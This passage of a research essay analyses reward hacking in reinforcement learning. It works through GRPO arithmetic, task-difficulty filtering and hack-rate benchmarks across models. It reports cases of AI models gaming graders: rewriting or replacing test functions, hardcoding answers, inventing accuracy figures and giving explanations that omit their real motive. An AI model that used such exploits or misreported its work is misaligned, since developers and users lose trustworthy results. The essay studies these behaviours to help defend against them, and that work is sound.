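In models whose reasoning Thaman could read, 72% of exploit episodes included an explicit rationale, often that the exploit was quicker or more practical. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for instance, invented accuracy figures and justified this as a way to produce a valid submission in limited time. This is some of the most direct evidence that models compare the effort of an exploit with that of a genuine solution. It is limited, though, because the 72% covers rationales of any kind, and a model that reasons in writing will give reasons for much of what it does, including honest work.

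A model's stated reason can also leave out what drove its choice. Raising or lowering the signal in *Breaking Bad* changed how often Qwen cheated, but Qwen still gave much the same excuse, that the test contained a typo, with no mention of the signal's effect.

A model's explanation of its output can change during training while the exploit stays the same. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) followed a model as it trained against a flawed grader. After discovering an exploit, the model first described its output as correct, later became unsure, and eventually acknowledged that the output failed the task but would pass the grader. Direct probes also showed that about a third of the model's recognition of how the exploit worked was missing from its written reasoning.

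Calm reasoning does not rule out pressure either. When Anthropic's researchers weakened Claude's "calm" signal, some of the resulting hacks came with outbursts in capital letters. Strengthening the "desperate" signal increased cheating just as much, but in some of those runs the reasoning was composed and methodical.

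## How reinforcement learning chooses between exploiting and solving

Many of the habits models bring to a task probably come from training. Whether training favours exploiting or solving depends on how often the model tries each one and how often each one passes.

### Two routes to one reward

Take a single task again. During training, the model tries an exploit with probability *x* and makes a genuine attempt the rest of the time. As before, the exploit passes with probability *q* and a genuine attempt with probability *p*. The average reward is

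*J* = *xq* + (1 − *x*)*p*.

A language model turns internal scores into probabilities, so it is easier to follow the log-odds of exploiting, θ = ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)). These are 0 when the model exploits half the time and about −6.9 when it exploits once in a thousand attempts. Each training step moves θ in proportion to the slope of the average reward. Since *x* changes with θ at the rate *x*(1 − *x*), that slope is

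d*J*/dθ = *x*(1 − *x*)(*q* − *p*).

The direction of change depends only on the sign of *q* − *p*. If the exploit passes more often than honest work, training makes it more common, however small the gap. The other factor, *x*(1 − *x*), affects the speed. It is 0.25 when the model exploits half the time and about 0.001 when it exploits once in a thousand attempts, so for the same gap, the rarer exploit grows about 250 times more slowly at first.

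Effort doesn't appear in the formula, so the difficulty of discovering an exploit matters much more here than the effort of using it.

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) derives the same rule for any number of strategies. A strategy's score rises in proportion to how often the model uses it times how far its reward exceeds the average. The paper also notes that a variant called natural gradient ascent gives the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe competing species. In that version, the log-odds move at a steady rate proportional to *q* − *p*, however rare the exploit is.

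The two versions predict different delays for an exploit that starts out rarer. Halving its initial frequency roughly doubles the time it takes to become common under the ordinary gradient, but adds only a fixed number of steps under the natural gradient.

### What a single success is worth

Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares a group of attempts at the same problem. It calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The advantage determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the attempt. If a share *m* of the attempts pass, each pass has an advantage of √((1 − *m*)/*m*) and each failure has an advantage of −√(*m*/(1 − *m*)).

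In a group of 16 attempts with one pass, the pass gets an advantage of 3.87 and each failure gets −0.26. With eight passes, each pass gets 1 and each failure gets −1. An exploit that is the only pass on a hard problem is therefore reinforced almost four times as strongly as one that passes alongside seven other attempts. The model learns nothing when every attempt fails, so on a problem it never solves honestly, it can learn only from exploits.

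Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, raise the same concern about lucky guesses. On a question with four options, guessing produces about four right answers in 16 attempts, and the algorithm can't distinguish them from answers the model worked out. Their alternative gives every correct attempt the same advantage, however many others in the group succeed. They tested it on mathematics and search tasks, but not on reward hacking.

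The large advantage comes from dividing by the standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that this division gives extra weight to very easy and very hard problems. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits it, so a lone pass among 16 attempts gets an advantage of 0.94 and each of eight passes gets 0.50. The ratio between them falls from 3.9 to 1.9.

The table applies the GRPO formula to an exploit that works 90% of the time, assuming that one attempt in a group of 16 uses it and the other 15 are genuine.

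| Honest pass rate *p* | *q* − *p* | Average advantage of the exploit attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 3.49 |
| 5% | 0.85 | 2.78 |
| 20% | 0.70 | 1.64 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| 80% | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| 95% | −0.05 | −0.16 |

Training discourages the exploit on a problem that the model solves 95% of the time, but encourages it more as problems get harder, and most strongly on problems the model cannot solve. So this calculation gives no reason to expect hacking to peak near the limit of the model's ability and then fall on harder problems.

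### How common the exploit is at the start

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested this arithmetic in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* by training a small Qwen model on mathematics problems, with another language model as the grader. Such graders sometimes accept worthless answers, like a lone curly bracket or the words "Thought process:". For each of 14 kinds of worthless answer, the researchers measured how often each of seven graders accepted it (*q*) and how often the model produced it before training (*x*). The product *xq* is the rate at which an exploit earns rewards at the start of training.

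Hacking took hold in 12 of the main runs. The first exploit to spread was the one with the highest product in all 12, but the one the grader accepted most often in only six. A grader that was more accurate on ordinary answers could also be easier to exploit. One grader accepted the lone bracket on 63% of problems, and hacking took hold in all three of its runs on hard problems. Another, which was less accurate on ordinary answers, accepted the bracket on 13% of problems, and hacking took hold in only one of its three runs on hard problems.

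The original model produced these exploits in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so Lyu and colleagues first mixed them into a short round of fine-tuning. In three comparison runs without this step, no hacking took hold within 300 training steps. With the fine-tuning, doubling an exploit's starting rate of rewards roughly halved the time it took to spread, as the ordinary gradient predicts.

Prime Intellect found a different pattern when it asked Llama 3.2-1B for stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded a single word. "Forgotten" appeared in 7.81% of stories before training and took 11 steps to reach half of them. "Midnight" started at 1.56% and took 18 steps. Under the ordinary gradient, the difference in steps would be much bigger. To reach half of the stories, the log-odds had to rise by 2.5 for "forgotten" and 4.1 for "midnight". The ratio of these increases is close to the ratio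 of the step counts, which fits the steady rate of the natural gradient.

The steady rate doesn't hold for rarer words. It predicts about 23 steps for "ocean", which started at 0.47%, but the word took 44. "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and was in 47.7% of stories after 100 steps. Each step used 128 stories, so "Tuesday" would have appeared about once every five steps at first, and training can't encourage a word the model hasn't written. The exact figures for rare words are unreliable, since 0.16%, 0.31% and 0.47% are what one, two and three appearances in 640 stories would give.

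Prime Intellect concludes that a hack's rarity delays it but doesn't prevent it. *Steering RL Training* reports a consistent result for Qwen3-4B, which at first tried to replace the test function in 0.09% of its answers. At 256 answers per step, that was about one attempt every four steps, which was enough for the exploit to take over.

The disguised answers in Wang, Joshi and colleagues' mathematics prompts also affected the speed of learning but not the outcome, since the reward ended close to 1.0 in every case. The researchers think this supports the cost argument, but the formula suggests a narrower reading. Harder hints lowered *x* or *q* at the start, but *q* rose above *p* with practice in every version, and after that the extra work made no difference.

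Examples of cheating in a model's earlier training can affect how often it cheats when reinforcement learning begins. Khalifa and colleagues first applied reinforcement learning to eight models on a number puzzle without giving them any example solutions, and only two learned to cheat. They then fine-tuned models on o4-mini's solutions, including the few that were hacks. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, which hadn't cheated before, now cheated in 80–90% of attempts at their peak. When the researchers repeated the training with Qwen2.5-7B but removed the hacks from the examples, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles. Examples aren't always enough, since Llama 3.1-8B never learned to cheat even after being trained on the hacks.

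A low starting frequency may also explain why EleutherAI had trouble getting Qwen models to hack. The lab varied the exploits and the training settings, and let models try again after feedback, but hacking grew about five times more slowly than reward. Some of that growth was spurious, because honest but buggy programs passed weak tests. Hacking became common only when the prompt asked for it.

Qwen3-4B learned to replace its test function in every unprotected run of *Steering RL Training*, although EleutherAI wondered whether Qwen models are unusually slow to generalise hacking from one problem to another. The two setups differed in an important way, because the same exploit worked on every problem in *Steering RL Training*, while EleutherAI used 26 kinds of exploit, each with its own flawed grader. A model that attempted exploits at Qwen3-4B's starting rate but spread its attempts evenly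 over 26 kinds would try each one about once in 110 steps. AISI had less trouble getting other models to hack. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports consistent hacking by GPT-OSS and Olmo-3 models on competitive programming problems.

Starting frequency is only part of the explanation. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 325 training runs on LeetCode problems and recorded when hacking first reached half of all attempts. Models that hacked more at the start sometimes took longer to reach that point, and more attempts per problem could make it come sooner. At a starting rate of 0.09%, a group of 64 attempts has a 5.6% chance of containing a hack, about four times the chance for a group of 16. A lone success among 64 also gets an advantage of 7.9, about twice what it gets among 16.

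### Whether honest work is still improving

Honest attempts also improve during training, so *p* changes while the exploit spreads. How common the exploit becomes can depend on how quickly *p* rises. Suppose an exploit always works, the model starts by using it in 0.1% of attempts, and the log-odds rise by 0.1 × (*q* − *p*) per step. If *p* stays at 20%, the exploit reaches half of all attempts after 86 steps. If *p* instead rises steadily from 20% to 100% over 100 steps, the exploit reaches only about 5% and then stops growing.

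Lyu and colleagues compared hard problems, which their model initially solved about 17% of the time, with easy ones, which it solved about 76% of the time. They ran 12 pairs of training runs, and the two runs in each pair differed only in their set of problems. In seven pairs, hacking took hold on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened. The exploitable graders initially accepted 19–23% of all answers on hard problems and 61–67% on easy ones, so an accepted exploit had an advantage of 1.7–2.0 on the hard set and 0.7–0.8 on the easy set.

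Difficulty can affect whether training reinforces an exploit at all, as well as how fast the exploit spreads. A worthless answer that the grader accepts 50% of the time scores above the average on the hard problems but below it on the easy ones, where training would discourage it. An exploit in another run failed for a similar reason. The grader accepted it 30% of the time, barely above the 26% average for all answers, and it never spread, although Lyu and colleagues had predicted that it would. The evidence for an effect of difficulty is limited because the easy and hard problems came partly from different sources. The hard problems were also still within the model's reach, so the comparison can't show what happens on problems the model has no hope of solving.

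Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, found a case in which training first discouraged an exploit and then reinforced it. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on LeetCode problems and let them rewrite the test function. For about ten steps, the models often rewrote the tests but added checks that their own programs failed. They then tried to solve the problems honestly for about 15 steps, with little success. After that, they went back to rewriting the tests and replaced the checks with print statements, which always pass. The same pattern appeared with five random seeds for each model. In terms of the formula, *q* was low for the first kind of rewriting and near 1 for the second, when *p* was still low.

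Wu and Tang also tested whether the models returned to hacking because they rarely solved problems honestly. When given easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never went back to rewriting the tests. Llama-3.2-3B solved fewer of them and did go back. Wu and Tang then limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each training step. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to hacking. This is the best evidence in these experiments that success at solving problems honestly reduces hacking, because the limit made honest solutions less rewarding without changing the problems or the exploit.

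Prime Intellect's main experiment suggests a more complicated relationship. Llama 3.2-1B was prompted to write a short text on a topic such as the benefits of exercise while following up to nine rules, such as using no commas or writing exactly five sentences. The reward combined the score for following the rules with a hidden bonus for including the word "silver". Changing the rules, or how the score combined them, changed the difficulty of the visible task.

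| What the visible score required | Visible score during training | Steps until half the hidden bonus |
|---|---|---|
| All nine rules at once | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Any one rule | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all nine rules | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

"Silver" spread fastest when the visible task was out of reach and slowest when the model was gradually improving at it. It also spread quickly on tasks the model had already mastered, which is surprising because those should have been the safest if hacking concentrated at or just beyond the edge of ability. Prime Intellect's explanation is that the visible and hidden rewards compete to shape the model, so the hidden bonus has no competition when the visible score can't improve, either because it is already perfect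 or because the task is too hard.

Dividing by the standard deviation could produce the same result. Suppose one text in a group of 16 contains "silver" and earns a bonus of 0.2. If all the visible scores are equal, that text gets an advantage of 3.9. If they vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, its average advantage is only about 0.9. Visible scores vary little on mastered and hopeless tasks, so the bonus has the most influence there.

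The result for mastered tasks doesn't apply to an ordinary pass/fail task. Prime Intellect added the hidden bonus to the task reward, so a model could follow every rule and still gain by writing "silver". On a task with a single pass mark, an exploit is an alternative to honest work and adds no reward once the model always passes. The result is more relevant where a grader adds up several scores, such as correctness and style. The experiment also used a tiny model, only 100 training steps and an exploit that saved no work, and differences of a few steps between settings could be chance. The exploit's fast spread on the hopeless task is easier to generalise, since it agrees with the GRPO calculation and Wu and Tang's results.

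In a related test, Prime Intellect banned the letter "v", so the model could not write "silver" without breaking a rule. This safeguard encouraged the hack instead of stopping it. Many ordinary words contain a "v", so the visible score stopped improving sooner, and the hidden bonus became the easier way to gain reward.

*Steering RL Training* provides less formal evidence. Its training set contained only medium and hard problems, excluding any that Qwen3-4B solved in all 16 trial attempts. The model could initially solve about 20% of the remaining problems. The project reports that the problems had to be hard enough to produce hacking within a reasonable number of steps, but gives no figures for easier sets.

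One of its runs also shows how an exploit can keep growing despite a penalty. Answers got 0.5 for correct formatting and another 3 for passing the tests, but a monitor with 90% accuracy cancelled the 3 whenever it flagged a hack. About 100 steps into the run, hacks therefore got an average reward of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8. This was much less than a correct solution got, but more than the 0.5 for a wrong answer without a hack, and the model often failed to solve the problem.

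In *Countdown-Code*, models began cheating as the share of puzzles they really solved levelled off or fell. The timing alone doesn't establish that they cheated because honest progress ran out, though it fits that explanation, and Khalifa and colleagues describe models that levelled off as turning to exploitation. The share solved is (1 − *x*)*p*, where *x* is the share of attempts that cheat and *p* is the pass rate of honest attempts. It falls when cheating replaces honest attempts, even if the model is as good at the puzzle as before. It can also level off while the model is improving. If *p* rises from 60% to 75% while *x* rises from 0 to 20%, the share solved stays at 60%. Measuring the honest pass rate throughout training, with the exploit removed, would show whether the cheating or the stall in honest progress came first.

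### How an exploit spreads to easier tasks

A model uses the same weights for every task, so an exploit it learns on hard problems can spread to easy ones. The formula doesn't account for this because it treats each task separately.

In *Steering RL Training*, Qwen3-4B sometimes tried to replace the test function even though its program was correct. Replacing the tests neither raised nor lowered its reward in those cases. In some runs, correct programs then became rarer towards the end of training. Once a replacement test accepts any program, a correct program earns no more reward than a wrong one, so the reward no longer preserves the model's ability to write correct programs.

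Deng and colleagues modelled this spread directly, using a simulator that estimates how much rewarding a hack on one problem increases hacking on the others. The estimated effect varies by problem and is strongest for one that requires counting the ways to colour a grid. In one answer, the model hardcoded the results for three grid sizes and returned 0 for every other size. The prompt in this version of the task included some of the tests, and such hardcoded answers were rare at first but eventually dominated training.

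Training on easy problems first also led to earlier hacking than many other orders did. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems until late in training, when few correct solutions compete with any hacks the model has discovered. They used the simulator to choose four other orders, which delayed the onset of hacking in real training runs by 97% on average compared with four standard orders.

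Exploits can also spread to a different kind of task. After Khalifa and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on number puzzles, its hack rate on HumanEval rose from 4% to 41%. HumanEval's coding exercises were no harder than before, and the model had not trained on them.

If hacking spreads like this, a model may learn to hack on much harder tasks than the ones it later hacks. Training would keep hacking confined to hard tasks only if exploits earned less reward than honest work on easy tasks the model could solve, for example because the exploits sometimes failed or were penalized.

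## How selecting harder training tasks favours exploitable ones

A model can learn an exploit only from the tasks its developers train it on. Developers choose those tasks largely by how often the model passes them, which can unintentionally raise the share of exploitable tasks.

### Keeping the tasks a model sometimes passes

*DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe, uses "dynamic sampling" to avoid groups of attempts that all pass or all fail, because the model learns nothing from them. The algorithm scores several attempts at each task, discards the task if the scores are all the same, and keeps drawing tasks until the batch is full. This matters more as training goes on, because the model solves a growing share of its tasks on every attempt. With dynamic sampling, training reached the same performance sooner.

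If a model passes a task with probability *r*, a group of *G* attempts has identical scores with probability

*r*^*G* + (1 − *r*)^*G*.

With 16 attempts, dynamic sampling discards a task with a 5% pass rate 44% of the time, and almost never discards one with a 50% pass rate. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that this loses hard tasks by chance, and gives them more attempts instead. With 64 attempts, the task with a 5% pass rate produces at least one pass 96% of the time.

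Many developers also filter their tasks before training or between its stages. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes retesting the tasks with the current model and removing the easiest, so that the minimum difficulty rises as the model improves. Reflection, a developer of open models, says in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that it started with several million tasks and kept nearly one million of the hardest good ones. Its model reliably solved about 10% of the competitive programming problems at the start of training and about 70% by the end. Reflection added a harder set of software tasks 83% of the way through training.

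Harder tasks seem to teach models more. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) tested this with reasoning problems that took between 2 and 20 operations. Reinforcement learning on problems of up to 10 operations, which the model had already learned to handle, made it more likely to succeed on its first try but no more likely to succeed within 128 tries. Training on problems just beyond that range, with 11 to 14 operations, raised the success rate within 128 tries on the harder problems. Developers therefore have a good reason to train on tasks near the limit of a model's ability, regardless of the effect on reward hacking.

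### What the score leaves out

A filter based only on the grader's score can't distinguish a task that the model solves 5% of the time from one that it hacks 5% of the time. As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate tasks. The model always solves 400, sometimes solves 300, and never legitimately solves the other 300, though it can hack 30 of those.

| Tasks | Before filtering | After filtering by score | After also checking how the model passed |
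|---|---|---|---|
| Always solved | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| Sometimes solved | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Never solved honestly, sometimes hacked | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Never passed | 270 | 0 | 0 |
| Share whose only successes are hacks | 3% | 9% | 0% |

The filter triples the share of exploitable tasks by removing 670 of the others. If the model then improves until it always solves half of the 300 middling tasks, the next round of filtering leaves 180 tasks, and the exploitable share rises to 17% unless the developer adds new tasks.

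This assumes that the model hacks each of the 30 tasks often enough for the filter to record a pass. If it hacks each one 5% of the time, the filter would record a pass on about 17 of them with 16 attempts per task, and on about 29 with 64 attempts. Giving hard tasks more attempts therefore keeps more of the tasks that the model rarely exploits, as well as more of those it rarely solves honestly.

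Once training has reinforced a task's exploit enough that every attempt passes, the filter drops the task as if it were mastered. So an exploitable task tends to stay in training for about as long as the model is still learning to exploit it.

*Occamy-1.0* (2026), a developer's report on a model for office work, illustrates this problem with a task that requires a broken tool. The model may still pass at least one of 16 attempts by reading the database behind the service directly. The developers might then select the task for training, which "turn[s] an incidental exploit into a reinforced strategy".

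Exploits alone can produce a pass rate in the range that developers want. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports an audit of a model's runs on Terminal-Bench, with eight attempts at each of 89 tasks. A judge model classed 24 of the 500 passes as hacks, and all 24 came from just ten tasks. Those ten tasks had 80 attempts in total, so hacks alone gave them an average pass rate of 30%. Terminal-Bench was used here as a benchmark, not a training set, but a filter based on pass rates would treat such tasks as suitably difficult.

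Lucky guesses can put a task in the same range. Reflection removed yes/no questions and others with easily guessed answers from its mathematics and science tasks because such questions can teach a model to guess.

### Evidence from real training sets

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether difficulty filters raise the share of exploitable tasks. Such a test would measure the share of tasks that a model passes only by hacking, before and after filtering. The closest study found mixed results.

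Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, audited SWE-Gym, a collection of software training tasks, for tests that reject correct fixes or accept wrong ones, and confirmed each error by running code. In a sample of 512 tasks, 74% of those that a small Qwen model never solved had a test that rejects correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Tasks with a zero pass rate were therefore more often faulty than merely hard. The Qwen team had similarly found in *The Verification Horizon* that unsolved tasks were much more likely to be of low quality.

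Filtering helps a little with this kind of flaw. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the never-solved tasks with sometimes-solved ones, the number of flawed tasks fell from 142 to 97. But the sometimes-solved flawed tasks supplied about a fifth of the groups that the model learned from, before (19.5%) and after (19.9%) the change. The tasks that the filter removed had contributed almost nothing to training. In one of the flawed tasks that it kept, the tests required a warning message to match the original developers' exact wording, which the task description didn't give, so training rewarded the attempts that reproduced that wording rather than every attempt that fixed the problem.

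Tests that accept wrong fixes matter more for hacking. At least 26% of the distinct patches that passed were wrong. If passes on rarely passed tasks came mainly from flaws in the tests, a very high share of the passing patches on those tasks should be wrong. The share of wrong patches was between 19% and 36% at every pass rate, which counts against a strong selection effect.

However, Zhang and colleagues measured this only after removing or repairing tasks whose tests reject correct fixes. Those are the tasks a model is least likely to be able to pass honestly. The researchers had also removed later versions of the code from the project histories, which prevented a common exploit. Many of the wrong patches were probably honest mistakes, such as fixes that break something the tests don't cover.

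Some tasks have misleading pass rates even after an audit. In the same study, Zhang and colleagues tried to write new tests to catch the wrong patches but failed for 81 tasks, most often because every passing patch the model had produced was wrong. A filter based on scores would still count those patches as successes.

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to write wrong patches that would pass the tests of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and it succeeded on 28. The 134 models and agents whose scores Rajan checked passed these exploitable tasks 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks that people had rated equally difficult. A filter that requires some passes would therefore probably keep exploitable hard tasks more often than other hard tasks.

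Most of the gap arose because the exploitable tasks were possible to pass, while some of the others may have been nearly impossible. When Rajan combined three runs of the attack and compared exploitable tasks only with others that the attacker could pass, a modest difference remained. The extra passes need not be hacks, but a selection effect is still possible because a filter also keeps tasks that are possible to pass.

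Gui's study began as a search for training tasks with highly variable rewards. Models looked for leaked answers on those tasks, but there were none to find, so this behaviour can't have caused the variation in rewards. The study shows that selecting for difficulty finds tasks on which models try to cheat, but not that cheating works on those tasks.

### Checking how a model passed

Developers can remove exploitable tasks if they check more than the score. Reflection's process for command-line tasks had several steps:

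1. The reference solution had to pass five times out of five, and a script that did nothing had to fail five times out of five.
2. A strong model had to solve the task within a set number of attempts.
3. A judge model examined the successful runs for hacking.
4. Another agent, equipped with a list of known kinds of exploit, tried to pass without a proper solution. Reflection dropped every task on which it succeeded.

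A working reference solution shows that a task can be solved, but the task may still be far beyond the model's ability. If such a task has an exploit, the model can pass it only by hacking. Examining the model's passing attempts can catch both impossible tasks and tasks that are too hard for it, if the judge recognises the exploit. Even after all these checks, Reflection sometimes saw new hacks during training and had to remove more tasks.

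The second step is also harder for a company training the strongest model available, because it has no stronger model to confirm that a task is solvable. A person can check instead. One founder told Barber and Denain that a task nobody has passed may be infeasible unless an annotator has solved it without seeing the answer.

Held-out tests, which the model can't see, can expose solutions that only fit the visible tests, but they need checking too. Rajan found that 62% of the tests a language model wrote to block exploits also rejected the reference solution. Adding such a test without checking it could turn an exploitable task into one that only hacks can pass. With a check against the reference solution, Rajan's method produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in one agent's training data.

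Additional tests may still miss many wrong patches. Zhang and colleagues added 493 tests to 143 tasks, but the tests caught only a quarter of the wrong patches in a sample from training. The model they trained with the new tests was hardly better at passing them than a model trained without them.

A task that seems secure may also become exploitable as models improve. The older Claude Sonnet 4 found exploits for only 11 of Rajan's 49 tasks, less than half as many as Sonnet 5.5. Developers therefore need to repeat their exploit checks with each stronger model, much as they repeat their difficulty filters.

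The audit seems worth its cost. Models trained on Zhang and colleagues' audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two benchmarks than models trained on the original tasks. Filtering by pass rate alone produced no such gain. The audit cost at least $1.30 per task, not counting some of the model runs, while Barber and Denain cite an estimate that labs spend about $2,400 on computing per training task.

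Discarding suspicious tasks may not reduce performance much. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) compared two rules for filtering tasks by difficulty. One removed 5% of the usable training signal and the other removed 28%, but the resulting models differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point. The experiment was too small to show that the rules were equally good.

Developers could also set a higher minimum pass rate, as *We need to RL less* proposes. A minimum of 25% would exclude a task that the model never solves genuinely but hacks 5% of the time. It would not exclude one that the model hacks 30% of the time. It would also lose some of the benefit of training on harder tasks. A commenter on the post suggests that a lab could compensate by training on many more of the easier tasks, but points out that nobody knows whether the model would then hack less overall.

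### How a plateau becomes a band

Filtering could make hacking concentrate near the edge of a model's ability even if the model is just as willing to hack tasks it never solves. In the 1,000-task example, suppose that a tenth of the tasks at every difficulty have an exploit. The model never hacks tasks it always solves, but on harder ones it uses any available exploit in 10% of its attempts. Before filtering, its hack rate is 1% on both the 300 tasks it sometimes solves and the 300 it never solves, so the rate plateaus as difficulty rises.

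A filter based on scores removes the 270 hopeless tasks without exploits. The hack rate on the sometimes-solved tasks is still 1%, but on the remaining hopeless tasks it rises to 10%, because all 30 are exploitable. These 30 tasks look difficult but solvable, since their pass rate under the grader is 10%. On a chart of hacking against the grader's pass rate, the hacks would appear to occur on tasks at the edge of the model's ability, although 30 of those tasks are far beyond it.

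If the developer also checks how the model passed and drops the 30 tasks, the remaining hacks do fall in a band, because they are all on tasks that the model sometimes solves honestly. As the model improves and the developer replaces the tasks it has mastered, the band moves to harder tasks.

The band applies to the training set, though, and doesn't necessarily limit what the model does after training. Users don't filter out requests that the model always fails. A model that learned an exploit on tasks near the edge of its ability could still use it on a task it can't genuinely solve.

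## Whether hacking rises, falls or moves as models improve

Whether better models hack more or less overall depends heavily on how quickly their tasks get harder. Developers choose the training tasks, while users and evaluators choose most of the tasks after training.

### From one task to many

Suppose a model hacks only on tasks beyond its switching point, the difficulty at which an exploit becomes worth more than a genuine attempt. Its overall hack rate is then

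*H* = *B* × *U*,

where *B* is the share of its tasks beyond the switching point, and *U* is the share of those tasks with an exploit that the model can find and will use.

In an invented set of tasks, a quarter would take a person 1–2 hours, a quarter 2–4, a quarter 4–8 and a quarter 8–16. An older model switches to exploits at 2 hours and uses one on 20% of the tasks longer than that. A newer model switches at 8 hours, but it is better at finding exploits and uses one on 40% of the tasks longer than 8 hours.

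| Model and tasks | Beyond the switching point | With a usable exploit | Hack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, 1–16 hours | 75% | 20% | 15% |
| Newer model, 1–16 hours | 25% | 40% | 10% |
| Newer model, 4–64 hours | 75% | 40% | 30% |

On the same tasks, the newer model hacks a third less than the older one. If people give it tasks four times as long, to match its greater ability, it hacks twice as much.

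The newer model has a lower average hack rate on the original tasks, but it hacks the hardest ones, which take 8–16 hours, 40% of the time, compared with 20% for the older model. All of the newer model's hacks on the original tasks are in this group.

The example assumes that the switching point moves outward as models improve, which may not hold for a model with almost no reluctance to exploit. In the log search, honest work was easy for o3, but the exploit was easier. For a model like that, nearly every task is beyond the switching point, and getting better at honest work barely reduces *B*. The example also assumes that *U* is the same for all tasks beyond the switching point, but the evidence only partly supports this plateau.

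### What each prediction assumes

For hacking to rise on a fixed set of tasks, *U* has to grow faster than *B* shrinks. In the example, *B* falls to a third of its earlier value, so *U* would have to more than triple, to above 60%. Such a rise can't continue indefinitely, because *U* can't exceed 100% and *B* reaches zero once the model prefers honest work on every task in the set. As long as ability keeps moving the switching point outward, hacking can keep rising only if the tasks also get harder.

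But hacking can rise even if those tasks lengthen more slowly than ability improves. Suppose they become only half a doubling longer (about 1.4 times) while the switching point moves out by two doublings. Then 37.5% of tasks are beyond the switching point, and the hack rate is back at 15%. If the tasks get any longer than that, hacking rises. Training tasks get harder by design, but users' tasks are less predictable, since someone with a better model may give it week-long projects and still ask it for short emails.

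The best argument for a rise is that better models find more exploits. Claude Sonnet 5.5 could exploit more than twice as many of Rajan's software tasks as Claude Sonnet 4. But *U* also depends on how often a model uses the exploits it can find. Suppose the older model in the example can find an exploit on 40% of the tasks beyond its switching point and uses half of them, while the newer model can find one on 80%. If the newer model also uses half, *U* is 40%. If training has made it use only a tenth, *U* is 8% and its hack rate on the longer tasks is 6%, less than half the older model's rate, even though the tasks have become harder in step with ability.

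Anyone who predicts that hacking will fall therefore assumes either that people's tasks will get harder much more slowly than models improve, or that developers will reduce models' use of exploits faster than greater ability lets models find more. Developers can do this by making tasks harder to exploit, or by making models more reluctant to use exploits, which also means they switch from genuine solutions to exploits only on harder tasks.

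The prediction that hacking moves with the edge of ability is about where hacking occurs, and it holds as long as the switching point moves outward. In the example, the switching point moves outward in both rows for the newer model, whether total hacking falls to 10% or rises to 30%. Hacking would move without changing in total only if tasks kept pace with ability and *U* stayed the same, and there is no particular reason to expect such an exact balance.

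### Models of equal ability

In Thaman's benchmark, ability alone doesn't determine how much models hack. o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 succeed about equally often, but o3 hacks in 11.8% of runs on the standard tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 in none. Across all 13 models, the correlation between success rate and hack rate is only about 0.26, so differences in success account for about 7% of the variation in hacking.

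o3's success rate includes some runs in which it used an exploit, so its honest ability could be lower than Opus's. If all of its exploits led to successes, its honest successes would make up only 76% of its runs. But o3 could probably have done much of this work properly, since blocking the exploits barely changed the models' average success rate.

Training seems to explain more of the difference. Thaman compared models from the same company by how much their training emphasised reinforcement learning for reasoning. OpenAI's hack rates rose from 0.9% for GPT-4o to 11.8% for o3, with o1, o3-mini and o4-mini in between. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro hacked more than Gemini 2.5 Flash (4.6% against 0.8%). Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Thaman considers more focused on reasoning than the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5, hacked 3.9% of the time, while Sonnet 4.5 never hacked. Unlike the two DeepSeek models,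 the models in each of these comparisons aren't known to share the same initial training, so differences in ability or data may explain part of the gaps.

In these comparisons, the hacking rate rose between OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 but fell between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the newer model succeeded more often in both cases.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* has a similar spread on its leaderboard, which covers 12 models and 21 text games. The table shows five of the models. The last column averages the three kinds of exploit shown and a fourth, in which a model inserts text into what its opponent sees.

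| Model | Games won without hacking | Hidden answers | Bugs in the game | Opponent's instructions | Average hack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.3% | 0% | 28% | 2.9% | 8.5% |
| GPT-5-Codex | 52.6% | 23.6% | 40% | 26.5% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.8% | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% | 20.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 56.9% | 10% | 28% | 60% | 25.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.3% | 1.8% | 36% | 0% | 9.5% |

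GPT-5.4 and GPT-5-Codex win equally often when they don't hack, but GPT-5-Codex hacks almost three times as often. Across the 12 models, the correlation between this win rate and the hack rate is about 0.33, and it drops to 0.08 without Gemma 4 31B, the weakest player.

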